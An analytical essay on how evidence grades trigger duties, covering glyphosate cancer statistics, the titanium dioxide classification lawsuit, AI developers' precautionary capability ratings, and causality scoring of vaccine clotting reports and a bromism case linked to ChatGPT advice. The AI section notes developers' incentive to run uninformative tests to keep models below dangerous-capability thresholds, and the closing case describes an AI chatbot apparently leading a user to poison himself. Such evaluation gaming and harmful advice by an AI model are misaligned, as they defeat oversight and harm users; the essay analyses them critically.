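The trend test scores each of the four tumours among the 198 mice by its dose in thousands of parts per million, for a total of 5 + 30 + 30 + 30 = 95. There are 62,117,055 ways to distribute four tumours among 198 mice, and 1,210,300 of them give a total of 95 or more. The probability of a total that high by chance is 1.9%, so the trend is significant.

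The same calculation gives these results for two other sets of tumours that IARC considered.

| Tumours in male mice, from no dose to top dose | Top dose against controls | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney, first count: 0/49, 0/49, 1/50, 3/50 | 12.5% | 1.9% |
| Kidney, after a second review of the slides: 1/49, 0/49, 1/50, 3/50 | 32% | 6.5% |
| Blood vessels (haemangiosarcoma), a different study: 0/50, 0/50, 0/50, 4/50 | 5.9% | 0.4% |

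IARC gives lower figures for the trends: 1.6%, 3.4% and below 0.1%. The last two come from a standard approximation, which is unreliable when there are so few tumours. The difference matters in the second row, where a panel of pathologists re-examined the slides and counted a benign tumour in one untreated mouse. Including that tumour raises the exact trend result above 5%, while IARC's figure is below it. The EPA classed glyphosate as a possible human carcinogen in 1985, largely because of the kidney tumours in this study, and dropped that classification after the second review.

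EFSA discounted the rodent tumours for several reasons, the first being that the increases were not statistically significant in pairwise tests. In 2016 Christopher Portier, a statistician who had advised IARC's working group, and more than 90 other scientists argued that EFSA had set aside significant trends, contrary to international testing guidance. Under that guidance, a significant result in either a trend test or a pairwise test is enough to reject chance as the explanation. The EPA's 2005 cancer guidelines contain the same rule. EFSA scientists replied in 2017 that they had weighed the trends along with the other evidence, and that the increases were inconsistent between studies and occurred only at very high doses.

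Portier's group was right about the test. With no tumours in 50 controls, at least five of the 50 dosed mice must develop one for the pairwise test to give a p-value below 5%. If a dose caused kidney tumours in 6% of mice, the pairwise test would detect the effect less than one time in five. Requiring significance on both tests therefore makes it easy to miss a real increase in a rare tumour.

The EFSA scientists' point about consistency is stronger. The two mouse studies that IARC relied on used the same strain, but one found kidney tumours and the other blood vessel tumours, and neither found a significant increase in females. In rats, the tumours were benign and in the pancreas. They occurred in 1 of 58 control males, and in 8 of 57, 5 of 60 and 7 of 59 males at the low, middle and high doses. Here the pairwise test at the lowest dose was significant, but the trend across doses was not.

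### Historical controls and multiple comparisons

A tumour in a dosed mouse is weaker evidence against the chemical if untreated mice of that strain often get the same tumour. Assessors therefore compare a study with historical controls, which are the untreated animals from earlier experiments. EFSA discounted some of the tumour increases partly because the numbers fell within the historical range. Portier's group replied that the controls in the same experiment are the better comparison, since diet, housing and the pathologist's habits vary between experiments.

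Historical controls supported IARC's case on kidney tumours. Its working group cited a database in which only 1 of 725 untreated male mice of this strain had one. At that rate, four or more tumours among 198 mice would occur by chance about once in 5,000 studies. But the second review of the slides found one tumour among the 49 controls, which would have a probability of only about 7% at the same rate, so the true background rate in that colony may have been higher.

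The other difficulty is the number of tests. A pathologist who examines 20 organs in both sexes makes 40 comparisons, and at the 5% threshold about two of them should be significant even if the substance is harmless. An assessor can correct for this by multiplying each probability by the number of comparisons. The probability for the blood-vessel result would then rise from 0.4% to about 14%, and for the kidney result from 1.9% to 78%.

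That correction is too harsh for rare tumours. The trend test's p-value can fall below 5% only if at least three mice in the study develop the tumour. At the historical rate for kidney tumours, this would happen in about 3 studies in 1,000, so the chance of a false alarm is much lower than 5%. The correction is fairer for common tumours such as lymphoma. The evidence from mice is therefore suggestive, but an assessor can reasonably describe it as weak.

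### Hazard and risk

Kabat (2019), in *Who's Afraid of Roundup?*, blames the conflict on IARC's practice of assessing hazard rather than risk, which leads it to consider evidence no matter how irrelevant it is to actual exposure. This is the most common explanation of the disagreement, and it is correct for some verdicts. For example, a joint meeting of the World Health Organization and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization concluded in 2016 that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic risk to people "from exposure through the diet", which is compatible with IARC's hazard classification.

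In 2016 the EPA called glyphosate not likely to be carcinogenic "at doses relevant for human health risk assessment", which builds exposure into the hazard category. Dose matters here because the mice that developed most of the kidney tumours ate food that was 3% glyphosate, and the top dose in the second study would correspond to 70 grams a day for a 70-kilogram person.

But EFSA also assessed hazard. At least for pure glyphosate, it answered the same question as IARC and reached the opposite conclusion, so the distinction between hazard and risk cannot explain their disagreement.

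### The human evidence

In 2015 the human evidence came mainly from case-control studies of past pesticide use. IARC recalculated a published meta-analysis of six studies and found that exposed people had 1.3 times the risk of non-Hodgkin lymphoma (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.65). The only cohort study among the six, the Agricultural Health Study of licensed pesticide users in Iowa and North Carolina, found no clear increase in risk (relative risk 1.1, interval 0.7 to 1.9).

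A much larger analysis of that cohort, published in 2018, covered 54,251 people, of whom about 83% had used glyphosate and 575 had developed non-Hodgkin lymphoma. The heaviest users had 0.87 times the risk of people who had never used it (interval 0.64 to 1.20). Reuters reported in 2017 that Aaron Blair, who chaired IARC's working group, knew during the review of unpublished results from the cohort that showed no link. The group did not consider them because IARC's rules limit it to public evidence.

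In 2019 Luoping Zhang and colleagues pooled the new cohort result with five case-control studies, taking the most heavily exposed group from each. They found a relative risk of 1.41 (interval 1.13 to 1.75). For an American with a lifetime risk of about 2%, that would mean a risk of just under 3%. Three of the five researchers, Zhang, Emanuela Taioli and Lianne Sheppard, had sat on the panel that reviewed the EPA's evaluation (FIFRA Scientific Advisory Panel, 2017).

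The pooled excess comes mostly from the case-control studies, where better recall among patients could exaggerate the link, a concern also raised about the early smoking studies. The cohort avoided that problem, but more than a third of its members did not answer the follow-up questionnaire, so the researchers had to estimate their later use. Random errors in those estimates tend to hide a real effect, which is a particular worry because glyphosate use rose steeply after the cohort began.

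By Cornfield's inequality, another pesticide that raised the risk of lymphoma could explain the whole excess if it were about 1.4 times as common among heavy glyphosate users and had a strong enough effect. Some of the studies adjusted for other pesticides and still found an excess, but farmers use many products and don't always remember them accurately.

The agencies described this evidence in similar terms but drew different conclusions from it. IARC rated it "limited", while the German institute that drafted the European assessment wrote that there was no unequivocal evidence of a clear and strong association. Portier's group pointed out that this means only that the evidence is not "sufficient", which IARC had also said. The EPA considered its category for such cases, "suggestive evidence of carcinogenic potential", but rejected it because, it said, other evidence contradicted the supporting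 findings.

### Courts, a retraction and a new rat study

In June 2022 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that substantial evidence did not support the EPA's classification of glyphosate as "not likely to be carcinogenic". The judges saw a conflict between this confident classification and the EPA's statement that it could reach no conclusion about non-Hodgkin lymphoma. They also found that the EPA had departed from its own guidelines when it discounted the rodent tumours. Some of the agency's scientists and advisers had already criticised the classification, according to EHN's *New analysis raises questions about EPA's classification on glyphosate weed killer*. The EPA withdrew its decision that September but said its scientific findings were unchanged.

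EFSA, by contrast, reviewed glyphosate again and in July 2023 reported no critical area of concern. Member states did not reach the majority needed to renew or reject the approval, so the European Commission renewed it until December 2033.

In late 2025 the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* retracted a 2000 review by Williams, Kroes and Munro that had found Roundup safe. Regulators and researchers had cited it for 25 years. The journal's editor cited the review's reliance on unpublished Monsanto studies for its conclusions on cancer, and court documents suggesting that Monsanto employees had helped write it without acknowledgement. The retraction removes little primary evidence, because regulators hold the underlying studies. But anyone who counted the review as independent confirmation of those studies counted the same evidence twice.

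In 2025, researchers at the Ramazzini Institute in Italy published a new animal study. They gave rats pure glyphosate or one of two commercial formulations from before birth until the age of two, at daily doses of 0.5, 5 and 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The lowest dose equals the European acceptable daily intake. They reported increases in tumours at many sites, including leukaemia at an early age. The design addresses two objections to the older studies, because the doses were much lower and the rats were also given products that people use. But it is more exposed to the problem of multiple comparisons, because it tested three substances in both sexes and examined many organs. Pathologists working with US agencies had also disputed the institute's diagnoses of leukaemia and lymphoma in earlier studies. The leukaemia result needs an independent reading of the slides and a repeat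 in another laboratory.

The US Supreme Court decided *Monsanto v. Durnell* in June 2026 without ruling on whether glyphosate causes cancer. A Missouri jury had awarded John Durnell $1.25 million because Monsanto had not warned him of the risk. The justices held, seven to two, that federal pesticide law bars such claims when the EPA has approved a label without a cancer warning. The National Law Review's *SCOTUS* (2026) describes the holding as applying at least where the agency has evaluated the risk. Portier and Sheppard were among the scientists who supported Durnell in a *Brief as Amici Curiae in Support of Respondent* (Landrigan, Sheppard and colleagues, 2026).

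The ruling makes the EPA's way of weighing evidence more important, because jurors who find IARC's reading more convincing can no longer act on it in a case about a missing warning. The majority noted that critics with new evidence may petition the EPA to change or cancel a pesticide's registration (quoted in Coastal Review, *Supreme Court sides with herbicide maker in lymphoma case*, 2026).

### How much of the gap lies in the rules

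One way to separate the effect of IARC's rules from that of its evidence is to apply the rules to evidence the working group did not use. If the group had accepted all the company assays on DNA damage and lowered its mechanistic rating from strong to limited, glyphosate would still have been in Group 2A because of the human and animal ratings. If the group had also had the 2018 cohort result and lowered the human rating to inadequate, glyphosate would have fallen to Group 2B, "possibly carcinogenic", but not to "unlikely".

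If EFSA had applied IARC's rules to its own evidence, the same two mouse studies would have counted as sufficient evidence in animals, because malignant tumours rose with dose in both and IARC accepts such increases in two independent studies of one species. EFSA's "very limited" human evidence would probably have become "limited", and the result would again have been Group 2A.

The rules therefore explain most of the difference between the verdicts, although the disagreement over DNA damage comes mostly from the choice of studies. The EFSA scientists similarly wrote in their 2017 reply that different data could only partly explain the divergence.

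Under IARC's rule, two positive experiments are enough for "sufficient" evidence, however many negative ones there are, so adding studies makes a false positive more likely. Suppose any one study of a harmless substance has a 10% chance of showing a misleading increase in malignant tumours. The chance of at least two such results is 1% with two studies and 8% with five, the number of mouse studies listed in the company review article. If IARC opened its reviews to unpublished company studies, as its critics want, it would also need a rule for counting the negative ones.

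## Titanium dioxide: how evidence categories trigger legal duties

IARC's classification of glyphosate had no direct effect in EU law, because the EU classifies carcinogens under its own rules. If the EU had put glyphosate in one of its top two cancer categories, its pesticide law would normally have barred the 2023 renewal of glyphosate's approval. Because these categories have such large legal effects, companies contest them in court. One such case concerns titanium dioxide, the white pigment in paint, plastics, paper and many cosmetics.

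### The categories and their duties

The United Nations publishes the Globally Harmonized System (GHS), a common scheme for classifying and labelling chemicals, which countries adopt through their own laws. The EU did so in its 2008 regulation on classification, labelling and packaging (CLP). Both schemes use the same categories for cancer:

- Category 1A: known to cause cancer in people, largely on human evidence.
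- Category 1B: presumed to cause cancer in people, largely on animal evidence.
- Category 2: suspected of causing cancer, on evidence too weak for category 1.

According to REACH Online's *Classification criteria for substances*, assessors choose the category by strength of evidence and "additional considerations (weight of evidence)". The criteria for animal evidence in category 1B resemble IARC's for "sufficient" evidence. Under both, two independent positive studies of one species can be enough. A single positive study can also qualify if the tumours are unusually frequent or appear unusually early.

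Unlike IARC's table, CLP lets assessors choose a lower category even when those conditions are met, for example because the tumours appeared only at extreme doses. They can disregard the tumours only if strong evidence shows that the mechanism is irrelevant to people. CNRS (2025), the French national research centre, adds that the category does not indicate the level of risk.

The legal effects differ sharply between categories 1 and 2.

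| | Category 1A or 1B | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Label | "Danger": may cause cancer | "Warning": suspected of causing cancer |
| Share of a mixture that normally gives the mixture the same category | 0.1% | 1% |
| Sale to the public | Banned above the limit once the European Commission lists the substance, with exceptions such as medicines | No general ban |
| Pesticides | No approval for the active ingredient unless exposure is negligible, with rare exceptions | No automatic bar |
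| Cosmetics | Banned, with narrow exceptions | Banned unless the EU's scientific committee on consumer safety finds the use safe |

Other laws use the same threshold. Latvia's workplace rules on carcinogens, published by Likumi.lv, cover substances that meet the criteria for category 1A or 1B. CHEManager's *ECHA Labels TiO2 a Category 2 Carcinogen* notes that a category 1B substance also becomes a candidate for the EU's list of substances of very high concern.

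### Two studies of rats

In 2016 the French agency ANSES proposed classifying inhaled titanium dioxide in category 1B. The consultancy RPA counts 18 plants in the European Economic Area that make the pigment, with a combined output worth about €3 billion a year. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) received 514 comments on the proposal, and all the companies and trade groups that commented opposed any classification.

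In its *Opinion proposing harmonised classification and labelling at EU level of Titanium dioxide* (2017), ECHA's Committee for Risk Assessment found no reason for concern about swallowing the pigment or putting it on the skin. The case for classification rested mainly on two studies in which rats breathed the dust for two years.

| | Lee and colleagues, 1985 | Heinrich and colleagues, 1995 |
|---|---|---|
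| Rats | Both sexes | Females only |
| Particle size | 200 to 300 nanometres | 15 to 40 nanometres |
| Daily exposure | 6 hours | 18 hours |
| Concentration at which tumours increased (mg per cubic metre of air) | 250 | About 10 |
| Benign lung tumours (adenomas) | 12 of 77 males and 13 of 74 females, against 2 of 79 and 0 of 77 untreated | 4 of 100, against 0 of 217 untreated |
| Malignant lung tumours | 1 female | Adenocarcinoma in 13 of 100, against 1 of 217 untreated; squamous cell carcinoma in 4 of 100 |
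| Titanium dioxide in the lungs after two years | 665 mg | About 40 mg |

The main objection to both studies was lung overload. Cells called macrophages engulf dust in the lungs and carry it away. If they take in too much, they slow down, the dust accumulates, and the lasting inflammation that follows can damage DNA and lead to tumours. Many kinds of dust that barely dissolve can cause this in rats. If the rats' lungs had stopped clearing dust altogether, the tumours would be doubtful evidence of a cancer risk to people.

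To judge how overloaded the rats were, the committee used a rough rule by the toxicologist Paul Morrow. Clearance slows once particles fill 6% of the macrophages' volume and almost stops at 60%. The calculation went as follows:

1. A rat's lungs contain about 25 million macrophages, with a total volume of 25 cubic millimetres. Sixty per cent of that is 15 cubic millimetres.
2. Solid titanium dioxide weighs 4.3 mg per cubic millimetre, so the macrophages reach the 60% limit at about 65 mg.
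3. The 40 mg in Heinrich's rats would fill 9.3 cubic millimetres, or 37% of the volume, which the committee rounded to 40%.

By the same calculation, the 665 mg in Lee's rats would fill the macrophages six times over. The committee judged that exposure excessive and held that Lee's results could not support a classification on their own. It accepted Heinrich's study. France had marked that study down for using only females and a single, varying concentration, but the committee cited an outside appraisal using OHAT's method that had rated it highly.

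### Why the committee chose category 2

The committee counted experiments with similar dusts and so considered one condition for category 1B met, which was to have two independent studies in one species. It still chose a lower category because the tumours had appeared only in rats, mostly late in life and only when macrophages were heavily loaded with particles. There was also probably a threshold below which the tumours would not occur, and other animals and people seemed less sensitive.

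It also rejected the industry's case for no classification, because human lungs keep some particles in the air sacs, where the rats' inflammation began, and adenocarcinoma is a common human lung cancer. Some coal miners' lungs had also held as much dust as rats' lungs can accumulate only when overloaded.

Studies of workers had not shown a consistent link with lung cancer, but the committee thought they could easily have missed one. In the largest study, of 15,017 workers at 11 European companies, average exposures were at most about 0.7 mg per cubic metre. Even under assumptions the committee called over-conservative, that exposure would add only 0.3 to 1.4 percentage points to a lifetime lung cancer risk of 5% to 7%. Like the 300 harmless answers from an AI model, these studies are weak evidence against an effect too small for them to detect.

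The Commission followed the committee and listed titanium dioxide powder in category 2 if at least 1% of its particles are 10 micrometres or less across. It added a note that the hazard arises when people inhale enough dust to "significantly" impair the lungs' ability to clear particles, as quoted in the General Court of the European Union's *CWS Powder Coatings GmbH v European Commission* (2022).

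### The step that the courts faulted

Manufacturers, importers and users of the pigment sued, and in November 2022 the General Court annulled the listing. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court annuls the Commission Delegated Regulation of 2019* (2022), the first error was the density the committee used. Tiny particles clump together with gaps between them, so a milligram of clumps takes up more room than a milligram of solid pigment.

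By the committee's own figures, if gaps made up half of each clump, their density would fall to 2.15 mg per cubic millimetre, and the 40 mg in Heinrich's rats would fill 74% of the macrophages' volume. Any density below about 2.7 would take the rats past the 60% limit that the committee had used to call Lee's study excessive.

Direct measurements separated the two studies much less clearly than Morrow's calculation did. Heinrich's rats took about a year to clear half the dust, compared with two to three months for untreated rats. When other researchers exposed rats to Lee's highest concentration for four weeks, they measured 330 days, though a 13-week experiment gave 838. So the committee had some evidence that clearance in Heinrich's rats had slowed without stopping, but it relied on Morrow's calculation to tell the two studies apart.

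The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, upheld the annulment in August 2025 on a narrower ground. *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025) explains that the General Court should not have decided for itself which density was appropriate, because that required a scientific assessment. The judges still agreed that the committee had failed to consider all the relevant factors. *Titanium Dioxide* (Kila, 2025), a commentary from a law firm that welcomed the ruling, quotes their finding that the opinion "contained nothing" to show that the committee had considered clumping when it chose the density. The committee knew that the particles clump, and its opinion mentions this when discussing where they settle in the lungs, but not when calculating how much room they take up there.

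The committee's error therefore came before it combined any streams of evidence, when it judged the reliability of one study using a single unexplained figure for density. The courts did not find that titanium dioxide is harmless, and the Court of Justice did not object to how the committee had balanced the studies of rats and workers. It also rejected the view of its adviser, Advocate General Ćapeta, that treating one study as decisive conflicts with a weight of evidence approach. Heinrich's study was decisive in practice because, with Lee's set aside, no other inhalation study of titanium dioxide had found an increase in tumours, and the experiments that put the dust directly into rats' windpipes were an unrealistic test of breathing it. If the committee had checked its conclusion with Heinrich's study left out, as EFSA's guidance recommends, it would have seen how much depended on the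 density figure.

Antoine Bailleux criticises the Court of Justice for relying on conceptual distinctions to avoid a genuine review of scientific errors. The line is thin, since judges must know some science to decide that clumping is relevant. But it matters in practice, because an agency can repair a missing explanation by doing the analysis. If the committee could justify a high enough density, Heinrich's study might become usable again.

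A second obstacle would remain, because the General Court had also held that the regulation covers only substances with an "intrinsic" capacity to cause cancer. It found that titanium dioxide's hazard depended instead on the particles' size, form and quantity. The Court of Justice did not rule on this point. The argument from quantity is weak, because every carcinogen needs some dose, and the amount people inhale affects the risk, not the hazard. The better argument is that many dusts cause the same tumours in rats, so the harm may have little to do with titanium dioxide itself. Ćapeta replied that hazards from a substance's physical form should count too, because the regulation exists to protect health.

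### Pressure on the grade

Because the duties are automatic, regulators need not debate separately whether a category 1B substance belongs in household products, pesticides and face cream. The drawback is that everyone with money at stake concentrates on the classification. The 514 comments, and a lawsuit decided on the density of a clump of particles, are what one would expect when a difference of one category has such large legal consequences.

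Assessors may feel that pressure too. CLP categories are supposed to depend on the hazard alone, and the opinion contains no sign that the committee considered the cost to industry. But the committee moved from 1B to 2 by weighing eight considerations without stating how much weight it gave each one, so an outsider cannot verify that the consequences played no part.

An evidence grade that triggers no legal duties attracts less pressure, but it may also change little. IARC had already placed titanium dioxide in Group 2B, based on sufficient animal evidence and inadequate human evidence, but this created no labelling duty in the EU. That duty came only after France used the CLP procedure, and the annulment removed it although the evidence of tumours in rats had not changed.

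The cosmetics rule for category 2 is a useful compromise. The grade triggers a safety review of the particular use, and companies can then argue about exposure openly instead of arguing for a lower grade. The drawback is that each use needs its own review.

### When developers "cannot rule out" a capability

AI developers have also tied duties to ratings, but some of these duties apply while the evidence is still unsettled. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, a model rated "High" needs safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical" also needs them during development. In July 2025 OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, High in biology. It said in the *ChatGPT agent System Card* that this was a precaution and that it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological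 harm.

OpenAI restricted work on GPT-6 Astra a few weeks before it found that the model had reached the Critical level for cyber capabilities. On 7 August 2026, according to Reuters, it said that it could not rule out that level, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September it said that Astra was the first model to cross that threshold, and that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities.

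This reverses the burden of proof. Suppose, with invented numbers, that evaluators see a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous capability. If duties begin only when evaluators are 95% sure the model has the capability, they need evidence that is 76 times as likely if it has the capability as if it doesn't. If duties apply until evaluators are 95% sure the model lacks the capability, the developer needs evidence that is about five times as likely if it lacks the capability as if it has it. Without such evidence, the model is unrestricted under the first rule and restricted under the second.

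CLP first requires someone to show that a substance causes tumours in animals. The burden of proof then reverses, and the tumours count against the substance unless the mechanism has been conclusively excluded in people. For AI, it makes more sense to put the burden on the developer from the start, because the developer controls the model and can run the missing tests. If evaluators instead had to prove that a model had crossed a threshold, developers would have an incentive to run uninformative tests, because those would keep the model below the threshold.

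In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not crossed CB-2, the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. "Not crossed" could mean that the evaluators had ruled out the capability or that they had too little evidence of it, and readers need to know which.

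If developers can never rule out a capability, every new model will get the same precautionary rating, and the rating will no longer distinguish dangerous models from the rest. The rating given to ChatGPT agent also does not show that it could help a novice build a weapon. The companies write the thresholds and grade the evidence themselves, so an outsider who finds an unexplained number in a decisive test has no equivalent of the General Court to review it. Developers could reduce these problems by publishing, with each precautionary rating, the probability they assign to the capability and the test result that would lead them to lift the rating.

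## Vaccine clotting cases and AI incident reports: judging causes from case reports

The committee that assessed titanium dioxide could consult controlled experiments on rats. Drug regulators often start with much less, such as a doctor's report that one patient fell ill after taking a medicine. Such a report has no comparison group, and people who take medicines also fall ill for other reasons. Regulators have still found rare side effects from these reports, including a clotting disorder that followed AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine in 2021. Reports that an AI system harmed somebody are usually also single cases with no comparison group, so this section examines how far the regulators' methods apply to them.

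### Grading a single case

Causality assessment means judging how likely it is that a drug caused an event in one patient. The World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden developed the WHO-UMC system, which sorts reports into six categories.

| Category | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible timing; no disease or other drug can explain the event; it eases plausibly when the patient stops the drug; it is a specific, recognisable disorder; it returns when the patient takes the drug again, if that test is needed |
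| Probable | Reasonable timing; another cause is unlikely; reasonable response to stopping |
| Possible | Reasonable timing, but disease or other drugs could also explain the event; information on stopping may be missing |
| Unlikely | The timing makes a link improbable, and other explanations are plausible |
| Conditional | Assessors need more data or are still examining them |
| Unassessable | The information is insufficient or contradictory, and nobody can add to it |

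Assessors usually begin with "possible" or "probable" and move up or down until the criteria fit. Giving the drug again (a rechallenge) is a powerful test because a coincidence is unlikely to happen twice, but it is rarely ethical. A "certain" rating also requires a specific disorder, so a severe allergic reaction straight after a drug that the patient has taken before can qualify, but an ordinary headache can't, even if it comes back with every dose.

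Naranjo and colleagues at the University of Toronto replaced this overall judgement with a questionnaire. An answer of "do not know" scores 0.

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Are there previous conclusive reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 |
| 2. Did the event appear after the patient took the drug? | +2 | −1 |
| 3. Did it improve when the patient stopped the drug or took a specific antidote? | +1 | 0 |
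| 4. Did it reappear when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 |
| 5. Could other causes have produced it on their own? | −1 | +2 |
| 6. Did it reappear when the patient took a placebo? | −1 | +1 |
| 7. Did tests find the drug in the body at toxic levels? | +1 | 0 |
| 8. Did it get worse with a higher dose or better with a lower one? | +1 | 0 |
| 9. Had the patient reacted similarly to this or a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 |
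| 10. Does objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 |

Totals run from −4 to +13. According to *Causality and preventability assessment of adverse drug reactions and adverse drug events*, 9 or more means a definite reaction, 5 to 8 probable, 1 to 4 possible, and 0 or less doubtful.

The questionnaire suits a daily pill better than a vaccine, because a patient can't stop a vaccine once it has been given. *Herpetic anterior uveitis following COVID-19 vaccines*, a case series on an eye inflammation, gave every case a total of 2 points: +2 because the inflammation followed the vaccine, −1 because other causes were possible, and +1 for objective evidence. The first patients with the new clotting disorder could have scored at most 5, and only if their doctors had ruled out every other cause.

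Neither method measures a probability. According to the WHO-UMC guidance, no such system has been shown to estimate precisely and reliably how likely the link is, and the main benefit of a standard procedure is that it reduces disagreement between assessors. *Causality, Severity, Preventability and Predictability Assessments Scales for Adverse Drug Reactions* notes that the Naranjo scale also examines one drug at a time and ignores interactions between drugs.

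### Comparing reports with other reports

Regulators also look for patterns across thousands of reports. They often don't know how many people took a drug, so they check whether an event makes up an unusually large share of the reports about that drug. The proportional reporting ratio is one measure of this disproportionate reporting.

| | Reports of clots in the brain's veins | Reports of other events | All reports |
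|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine A | 24 | 19,976 | 20,000 |
| Other vaccines | 10 | 99,990 | 100,000 |

The ratio is (24 ÷ 20,000) ÷ (10 ÷ 100,000) = 12, so the share of reports that involve clots is 12 times as high for vaccine A as for other vaccines. By a common rule of thumb, a ratio of at least 2 with three or more cases is worth investigating.

The ratio is easy to distort because it compares reports rather than patients. If vaccine A also gave many people sore arms and so attracted 100,000 reports in all, the same 24 clots would produce a ratio of only 2.4. If news coverage prompted doctors to report three times as many clots, the ratio would rise to about 36 even though no more people had fallen ill. A high ratio is therefore only what regulators call a safety signal, meaning information about an event that a medicine may have caused and that warrants investigation.

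### Clots after the AstraZeneca vaccine

In early March 2021, EMA's safety committee was examining reports of blood clots, some of which raised questions about a batch used in Austria. It found no evidence of a problem with particular batches or factories. By 16 March, about 20 million people in the UK and the European Economic Area had received the AstraZeneca vaccine. EMA's *COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca* (2021), a statement of 18 March, counted 469 reports of clots of all kinds, fewer than EMA expected in the general population.

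The committee therefore saw no increase in clots overall, but some reports described an odd combination of a low count of platelets, the blood cells that help form clots, and clots in unusual places, such as the veins that drain the brain. EMA had reviewed 18 cases of clots in the brain's veins and 7 of clots in many vessels at once. Nine of these patients had died. Most of the patients were under 55, and most were women, although some countries had given the vaccine mainly to groups that included many younger women.

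After using the case reports to decide what to count, the committee compared the number of reported cases with the number expected without the vaccine. Based on rates before the pandemic, it expected about 1.35 cases of clots in the brain's veins among people under 50 within 14 days of vaccination, but 12 were reported. For clots in many vessels, it expected fewer than one case and found five. It saw no similar imbalance in older people.

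If the true expected number was 1.35, chance would produce 12 or more cases only about twice in 100 million. Assessors picked the age group, time window and type of clot after seeing the reports, but even allowing for 1,000 such choices, the probability would be about 1 in 45,000. The background rate is the weaker part of the calculation, because COVID-19 itself causes clotting disorders and rates from before the pandemic may have been too low. They would have to be about five times too low for chance to have even a 5% probability of producing 12 or more cases. Any unreported cases would make the real excess larger.

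EMA said a causal link was possible but not proven. That was fair, because the comparison could make chance an implausible explanation but couldn't rule out a recent coronavirus infection in the same patients.

Laboratory work then supplied a mechanism. In *Thrombotic Thrombocytopenia after ChAdOx1 nCov-19 Vaccination*, Greinacher, Thiele and colleagues (2021) described 11 patients in Germany and Austria and tested for antibodies against platelet factor 4, a protein that platelets release. These antibodies also occur in a known reaction to the blood-thinning drug heparin, in which they activate platelets. The activated platelets form clots and are used up, which explains both the clots and the low platelet count. Greinacher and colleagues reported that blood from all 28 patients with the antibodies, who included further suspected cases, activated platelets in the presence of the protein without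 any heparin.

A Norwegian team under Schultz found high levels of the same antibodies in five health workers, who fell ill 7 to 10 days after their first dose. Three died. According to NEJM Journal Watch, none had the coronavirus antibodies that would indicate past infection, which made COVID-19 an unlikely cause. In Norway, 132,686 people had received a dose, so the rate was about 1 case in 26,500, some 30 times the rate implied by the 25 cases that EMA had reviewed among 20 million people. Norway had vaccinated many young health workers, and some cases elsewhere had yet to appear or reach EMA, so EMA's larger database gave a less accurate estimate of how common the disorder was.

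Merely detecting antibodies against platelet factor 4 in a patient with a clot is weak evidence that the vaccine caused it. *High Prevalence of Anti-PF4 Antibodies Following ChAdOx1 nCov-19 (AZD1222) Vaccination* found these antibodies in 29 of 43 vaccinated people who had no clots. If about two-thirds of vaccinated people have them anyway, detecting them multiplies the odds that the vaccine caused the clot by at most 1.5. But the levels in those 43 people were low, and their antibodies did not activate platelets. High levels of antibodies that do activate platelets are much stronger evidence. The Naranjo scale has no question that distinguishes these two results or adds points for evidence of a mechanism.

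EMA's *Meeting highlights from the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC) 6-9 April 2021* (2021) reports the committee's conclusion that the product information should list the unusual clots as a very rare side effect, meaning one that affects fewer than 1 person in 10,000. A week later, EMA's *COVID-19 vaccine safety update* (2021) called the side effect confirmed.

At the same meeting, the committee opened reviews of five reports of leaking blood vessels after the AstraZeneca vaccine and four of clots with low platelets after the Janssen vaccine, which also uses an adenovirus. It treated both as signals and did not conclude whether the vaccines were the cause. The analogy with the AstraZeneca clotting cases made the Janssen cases more credible than four cases would normally be, and analogy is one of Hill's viewpoints. One of the four had also occurred in a clinical trial.

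Regulators who agreed about the hazard made different decisions. EMA held that the AstraZeneca vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks. The Norwegian Institute of Public Health's *Norwegian-Danish study of rare side effects in connection with AstraZeneca vaccination published* (2021) advised against using it in Norway, which was still vaccinating with Pfizer and Moderna. For a country with alternatives, even a very rare fatal side effect can be reason enough to switch.

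*Thrombosis and thrombocytopenia after vaccination against and infection with SARS-CoV-2* later estimated the size of the effect from British records of 3.8 million people given the AstraZeneca vaccine. After the first dose, clots in the brain's veins were 4.1 times as common as expected (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 6.8). After a positive coronavirus test, they were 3.7 times as common as expected. Venous clots of all kinds were 12% more common than expected after the AstraZeneca vaccine and also after the Pfizer one. EMA's count of voluntary reports had missed this small excess, as such counts easily can. The identical figure for both vaccines suggests that the excess may reflect who got vaccinated and when, rather than an effect of the vaccines.

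Such studies could hardly have replaced doctors' first reports of the cases. *First-dose ChAdOx1 and BNT162b2 COVID-19 vaccines and thrombocytopenic, thromboembolic and hemorrhagic events* found only six clots in the brain's veins after vaccination in Scotland, too few to analyse.

### A man poisoned by bromide

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He soon had hallucinations and tried to escape. He had read about the harms of table salt, which is sodium chloride, but found only advice on cutting sodium, not chloride. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced the salt in his diet with sodium bromide bought online. Doctors once used bromide as a sedative, but too much of it causes bromism, a condition with psychiatric symptoms. After three months on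 this diet, his blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 230 times the top of the normal range.

The case contains two causal claims, that bromide made the man ill and that ChatGPT led him to swallow it. Assessors need to grade them separately. The scores below come from applying the Naranjo questions to each claim.

| Naranjo question | Bromide caused the illness | ChatGPT caused the swap | Version for an AI incident |
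|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Previous reports | +1 | 0 | Keep |
| 2. Event came afterwards | +2 | +2 | Keep, with dates from the log |
| 3. Improved on stopping | +1 | 0 | Did the person stop when the advice stopped or changed? |
| 4. Returned on a second exposure | 0 | 0 | How often does the same model version repeat the answer? |
| 5. Other causes | −1 to +2 | −1 | Keep |
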